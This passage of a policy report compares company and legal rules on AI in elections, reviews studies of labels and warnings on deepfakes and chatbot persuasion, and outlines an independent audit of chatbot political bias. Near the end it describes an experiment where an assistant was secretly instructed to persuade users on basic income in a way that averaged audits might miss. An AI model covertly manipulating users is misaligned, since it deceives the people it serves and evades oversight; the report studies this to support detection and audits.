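The companies that build LLMs can restrict honest persuasion, which an American legislature could hardly do. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and discouraging people from voting. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. On paper, a campaign that used ChatGPT to write a truthful leaflet would break the rule against political campaigning.

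In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its ban on most campaign content with a narrower ban on political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that involve targeting voters. A campaign can therefore use Claude to draft a speech, but not to write a different message for each voter on a list.

Google's policy on generative AI, last revised in December 2024, prohibits impersonating someone in order to deceive and spreading misleading claims about democratic processes, but it does not generally ban campaigning. Google's advertising rules require election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. In the US, these advertisers can target people only by age, gender and location, or by the content an ad appears beside.

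Since 2024, Meta has required a similar disclosure for political advertisements with photorealistic images or video, or realistic audio, but not for AI-written text. Advertisers on its platforms can't target people by political beliefs. The terms for Llama, the family of models Meta offers for download, forbid impersonating people without consent and presenting the model's output as human-written. Meta has few ways to enforce these terms on downloaded copies.

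OpenAI and Anthropic can ban accounts that break their rules, but they can't stop a campaign from moving to another model. The companies' tools have also produced material that their rules forbid, as the Brennan Center's tests of election fakes showed.

The table compares the main rules by medium. "Text" means a single message, and a dash means the rule doesn't cover that kind of influence.

| Rule | Video | Audio | Text | Conversation | Targeting |
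|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas deepfake ban | Banned for 30 days before election | – | – | – | – |
| Minnesota deepfake ban | Banned near elections | Banned near elections | – | – | – |
| Typical state disclosure law | Label | Label | – | – | – |
| Federal ruling on AI voices | – | Consent for calls | – | Consent for voice calls | – |
| California bot law | – | – | Deceptive bots must disclose | Deceptive bots must disclose | – |
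| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Label | Label | Label, unless a human reviews it | Must reveal it is AI | – |
| EU political advertising rules | Sponsor label | Sponsor label | Sponsor label | Only if it is a paid message | Explicit consent, no sensitive data |
| South Korea's election law | Banned for 90 days | Banned for 90 days | – | – | – |
| OpenAI (2025) | No campaigning | No campaigning | No campaigning | No campaigning | No campaigning |
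| Anthropic (2025) | No deceptive use | No deceptive use | No deceptive use | No deceptive use | No voter targeting |
| Google | Label in ads, no deceptive impersonation | Label in ads, no deceptive impersonation | No deceptive impersonation | No deceptive impersonation | Age, gender, location or context only |
| Meta | Label in ads | Label in ads | Llama: no posing as human | Llama: no posing as human | No selection by political beliefs |

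## Whether rules aimed at fake media miss the larger influence

A campaign that broadcasts an unlabelled deepfake of its opponent close to an election risks breaking the law in more than half of American states. Few rules apply to a campaign that uses an LLM to argue with a million voters by text message. Whether lawmakers have their priorities wrong depends partly on which method influences more voters and on what the laws are meant to prevent.

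### The charge against the focus on deepfakes

Valenzuela and Herasimenka wrote in June 2026 that "the obsession with deepfakes misses the bigger threat". They base this partly on the IPIE's finding that people have become more sceptical of AI-made images and readier to believe false AI-written text. They add that AI-written text is cheap, that anyone can adapt it to different readers in huge quantities, and that technology companies are building it into search engines, messaging apps and assistants.

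Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that AI-written text gets too little attention. They say policymakers were right to worry about deepfakes, and they don't call for repealing deepfake laws.

The claim about images is the least secure. Their article opens with Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, who shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv in March 2026. One case proves little, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so. People who laugh at seven-fingered hands may have learned to spot only that flaw. The experiments with clips of Pelosi and von der Leyen also suggested that a fake can hurt its target even when viewers doubt it.

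The claim about text has better evidence, but it concerns falsehoods, and most of what the chatbots said in the persuasion experiments was accurate. A rule against false AI-written text would leave most of that influence untouched.

The low cost of AI-written persuasion matters less than it seems, because an LLM doesn't make voters' attention any cheaper, and attention accounted for nearly all the cost of the conversations in the trials by Chen and colleagues.

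The point about everyday tools is the strongest, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure is already paying attention. Such voters may still be few. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that only 5.9% of people aged 55 and over said they were likely to use AI for political advice, while 84.2% said they were not.

The advice can also be lopsided without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. No campaign has to pay for such advice, and it need not contain a false statement, so neither a deepfake law nor a rule against misinformation would cover it. Valenzuela and Herasimenka are right that most rules leave out this kind of influence, but they don't show that it already moves more votes than fake media.

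### What deepfake laws are for

Counting votes may be the wrong way to judge deepfake laws. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1,000 voters to oppose a candidate by accurately describing her tax plan, and a fake video of her confessing to taking a bribe convinces ten voters that she took one. The chatbot persuaded far more people, but it gave them reasons they could check, and the candidate had to answer only for her own plan. The video deceived voters and made her appear to admit to a crime. Laws against forgery and defamation exist to prevent that kind of injury, however few people it affects, and a defender of deepfake laws can argue that they serve the same purpose.

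This defence fits a law that lets candidates sue over realistic fakes of themselves, but not a rule that requires a label on every use of AI in an advertisement, however harmless. If a legislature justifies its law as a way to protect election results, the number of votes does matter.

A court can also judge a fake more easily than an argument. It can usually establish whether a candidate said the words in a video, but it has no comparable test for an essay that calls a tax plan reckless. Finding out who made a fake can be harder. Nearly half the items in the IPIE's records of the 2024 elections had no known source. Deepfake laws are therefore likely to work best against campaigns that publish under their own names and worst against foreign operations.

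Free speech is another reason to treat AI-written persuasion and deepfakes differently. Most of what persuasive chatbots say is accurate, so a law broad enough to stop them from changing people's minds would mostly suppress true statements. Deepfake laws have only a limited advantage here, at least in the US, where several have also lost in court on free-speech grounds.

Defenders can add that secret persuasion, perhaps the most alarming use of AI-written text, has had little effect so far. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade its users openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. But few American rules on AI would stop a company from having its chatbot argue openly for a ballot measure. The experiment is also weaker evidence about users who raise a political subject themselves.

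### The view that both are minor

Simon and Altay would say this dispute is about two small problems, and that politicians' own willingness to lie matters more than AI in any medium. A review by the Usher Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, also looks beyond AI. It treats AI systems as one of several channels for false information, including mainstream media, private messages and advertising.

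Researchers could test part of this view by measuring how much of the misinformation people see comes from AI. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) describes a suitable method. In October 2025, researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For each platform and country, they drew a random sample weighted towards widely viewed posts, and professional fact-checkers rated the posts. The project also measured AI-generated misinformation for the first time. Sampling by views avoids the main weakness of incident databases, which don't account for how many people saw a clip. But the method covers only social media posts, so it leaves out chatbot conversations.

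Simon and Altay are probably right about averages, but that doesn't settle what lawmakers should do. A politician's ordinary lies are the hardest kind of falsehood to regulate in a democracy, and a smaller problem may be easier to fix. Political dishonesty and synthetic media also overlap, as when a Republican party committee published a deepfake of its opponent, Talarico. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly overview, criticises both the alarmist and the dismissive accounts because the evidence of impact is mixed.

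If ordinary falsehoods matter more than AI, the best remedies would be ones that work in any medium, such as corrections and independent reporting. But the measures legislatures have chosen mostly rely on identifying AI content and telling people about it, so their value depends on what people do with that information.

### Labels and warnings on synthetic media

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some labels described how the image was made ("AI-generated"), while others warned that it could mislead people. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

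On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations (SD) in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. In the first, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, about half as much as a label saying the image was manipulated. The strongest label in the second experiment, which said that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people, lowered belief by 0.34 SD. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

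Like many disclosure rules, California's requires only a statement that AI was used. A campaign can say that truthfully, but it is unlikely to warn viewers that its own advertisement could mislead them. A platform or fact-checker would have to add that warning, and someone would have to decide which advertisements deserve it.

Even a clear warning may leave much of a deepfake's influence in place. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed 275 Americans a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which the sound of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

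Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out | 10.4% | – | – |

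The specific warning removed about half the deepfake's influence, measured against the group that could not hear the confession. But nearly half of the people who received the warning still relied on the video. In another of the experiments, 54% of the people who agreed the video was a deepfake relied on it anyway.

General warnings may do more harm than good, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using them. In this experiment, such warnings didn't make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, but they did make people less willing to find Carter guilty, even when the recording was real. The specific warning also weakened the effect of the real recording, which is what a politician wants when dismissing genuine footage as fake.

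These results may exaggerate the problem. Carter was fictional, so participants had nothing else to judge him by, and some may have treated the video as part of his story, much as film audiences judge a character by crimes the actor only pretended to commit. Each group also had only 34 to 48 people, so the differences between warnings are imprecise. The same pattern appeared with a second deepfake, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

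Other attempts to strengthen the warning have been disappointing. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving participants reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning work better. A state that allows deepfakes as long as they carry a disclosure should therefore expect some of the damage to remain. Bans and quick removal could prevent more of it, but they restrict more speech.

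### Warnings about persuasive text and chatbots

Telling people that an AI wrote a persuasive message seems to make no difference to its effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, and others that a human policy expert had. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly all participants believed the label.

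The word "expert" may have reassured readers, so a plainer label might work better, but it might also backfire. The Debrief, a science news site, reports a study in which people often rated false information as more credible when it carried an AI label, perhaps because they took the label as a sign of objectivity.

Telling people that a chatbot may have an agenda works better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the view most academic economists share, without deceiving anyone.

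Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added facts suggesting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported that party, and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. People who had read that warning resisted the chatbot by writing and arguing more, and they trusted AI less afterwards. Among participants who had strongly held the misconception, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% did after the strongest one.

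A warning that helps people resist a manipulative chatbot can also lead them to dismiss an honest one that would have corrected a misconception, so it is hard to say how strong the warning should be. A perfect deepfake warning would remove all of the fake's influence, because a fabricated confession is not evidence of anything. But a warning about a chatbot whose claims are mostly true should not remove all of its influence.

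In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a neutral warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against people's views on housing policy or one of 15 other political issues. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 0–100 scale, which could be due to chance. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue did not make the warning significantly more effective.

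The 48% reduction is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because it averages percentage reductions across issues where the chatbot's success varied greatly. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning cut the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The warning helped by either measure. But people read it immediately before the conversation and answered immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether it would still protect them days later.

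In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased had a significantly smaller effect than the partisan warnings. The notice presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct and described chatbots as helpful tools. Orchinik and Rand warned readers that somebody might have told the chatbot to persuade them. The even-handed notice probably had less effect because people resist when they suspect a motive, and imperfection alone doesn't suggest one.

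Valenzuela and Herasimenka prefer to inform people before they see misleading content, and these results are the most direct support for that remedy in conversations. The evidence for static text is less encouraging. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning alone did not significantly reduce the effect of the misleading article.

Longer lessons have had mixed results. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people play an LLM in training. It made them less likely to be persuaded by an AI, but neither their AI knowledge scores nor their trust in AI explained the effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call news false, but no better at telling false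 stories from true ones.

### What disclosure rules and targeting limits could do

Bot disclosure rules, such as California's, require some automated accounts to say they are machines. This serves people's interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, and may lead some not to reply. Disclosure probably wouldn't make a bot less persuasive to those who do reply, since posing as a human made no difference in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues.

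The warning studies suggest a more useful disclosure, in which a campaign's bot could have to say who is paying for it and that it has been instructed to change the voter's mind. No one seems to have tested this wording in a real campaign, and a campaign would have a strong incentive to phrase it as gently as the rule allowed. Foreign influence operations would ignore the rule. A rule to expose hidden persuasion by a general-purpose assistant would have to make companies disclose any instruction to favour a political position.

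Limits on targeting would do little to weaken individual arguments, since personal information barely helped the chatbots in the British experiments, and a chatbot can learn what someone cares about by asking. They would have more effect on whom campaigns contact. Suppose one voter in ten is undecided and a campaign contacts 10,000 people. Without data, it reaches about 1,000 undecided voters. If half the people on its list are undecided, it reaches 5,000 with the same message. The EU's restrictions on sensitive data could reduce that advantage, and they also protect privacy. But they would equally hinder a campaign trying to find voters who need accurate information.

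### How an independent audit of a chatbot would work

Disclosure rules and targeting limits would not reveal whether a widely used assistant favours one side. A single user can't tell either, because a one-sided answer about a ballot measure may look reasonable on its own. An audit looks for a pattern across many answers.

As a simple example, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) compared chatbots to voting guides, a test it could run without the companies' help.

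A fuller audit could work as follows:

1. Auditors choose the questions. These should resemble what voters really ask, including questions about judges and ballot measures, on which people seek advice most.
2. They decide in advance what a fair answer would be. For voting advice, they can use a guide that matches positions to parties. For a ballot measure, a panel with members from both sides could agree on the facts and arguments that an answer should include.
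3. They invent users who differ only in their politics and ask the same questions on behalf of each. They repeat every question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary.
4. People who don't know which chatbot or invented user produced an answer score it for accuracy, omissions and the side it favours.
5. If the company allows it, the auditors read the chatbot's hidden instructions and the records of changes to the model.
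6. They publish the method and the results, then repeat the audit after each update and again shortly before the election.

The more times auditors repeat a question, the smaller the bias they can detect. Suppose a fair chatbot's answers on a ballot measure would favour each side half the time. With 100 answers, chance alone could easily produce a split of 58 to 42. To be reasonably confident of detecting a split of 52 to 48, auditors would need at least 2,500 answers. That is far more than a voter could check, but software can collect them with little effort.

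Hidden persuasion is harder to catch. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants with the modified assistant had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in only two or three. The assistant also argued against whatever view each person held, so an auditor who averaged its answers across all users might have found little overall slant. Reading the hidden instruction would have revealed the pattern at once, while comparing invented users with opposite views would have revealed it only if the auditors happened to test that subject.

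Auditors' access is therefore important. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a proposal by the AI Verification and Research Institute, founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, to grade audits by how much assurance they give, with higher grades when auditors receive more access. The IPIE (2024) went further, proposing a framework that would give independent auditors full access to models and data and make their findings public. The IPIE (2025) later found that current audits rarely involve independent auditors.

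An audit needs more than independence to be credible. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company's internal audit can easily become a way of appearing safe, and that external auditors need standards the industry did not write. The hardest part of writing standards for political bias is defining a fair answer. Some people would want every party to get equal space, while others would want the space to reflect the evidence or each party's support. Auditors can avoid part of this dispute by publishing how a chatbot treats each party and letting readers judge.

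An audit measures what a chatbot tells people, not how many of them change their vote. It also can't cover a downloadable model that a campaign runs on its own computers. But it can cover a popular assistant whose users know it is a machine and trust it to be neutral, a case that deepfake laws and bot disclosure rules both miss.
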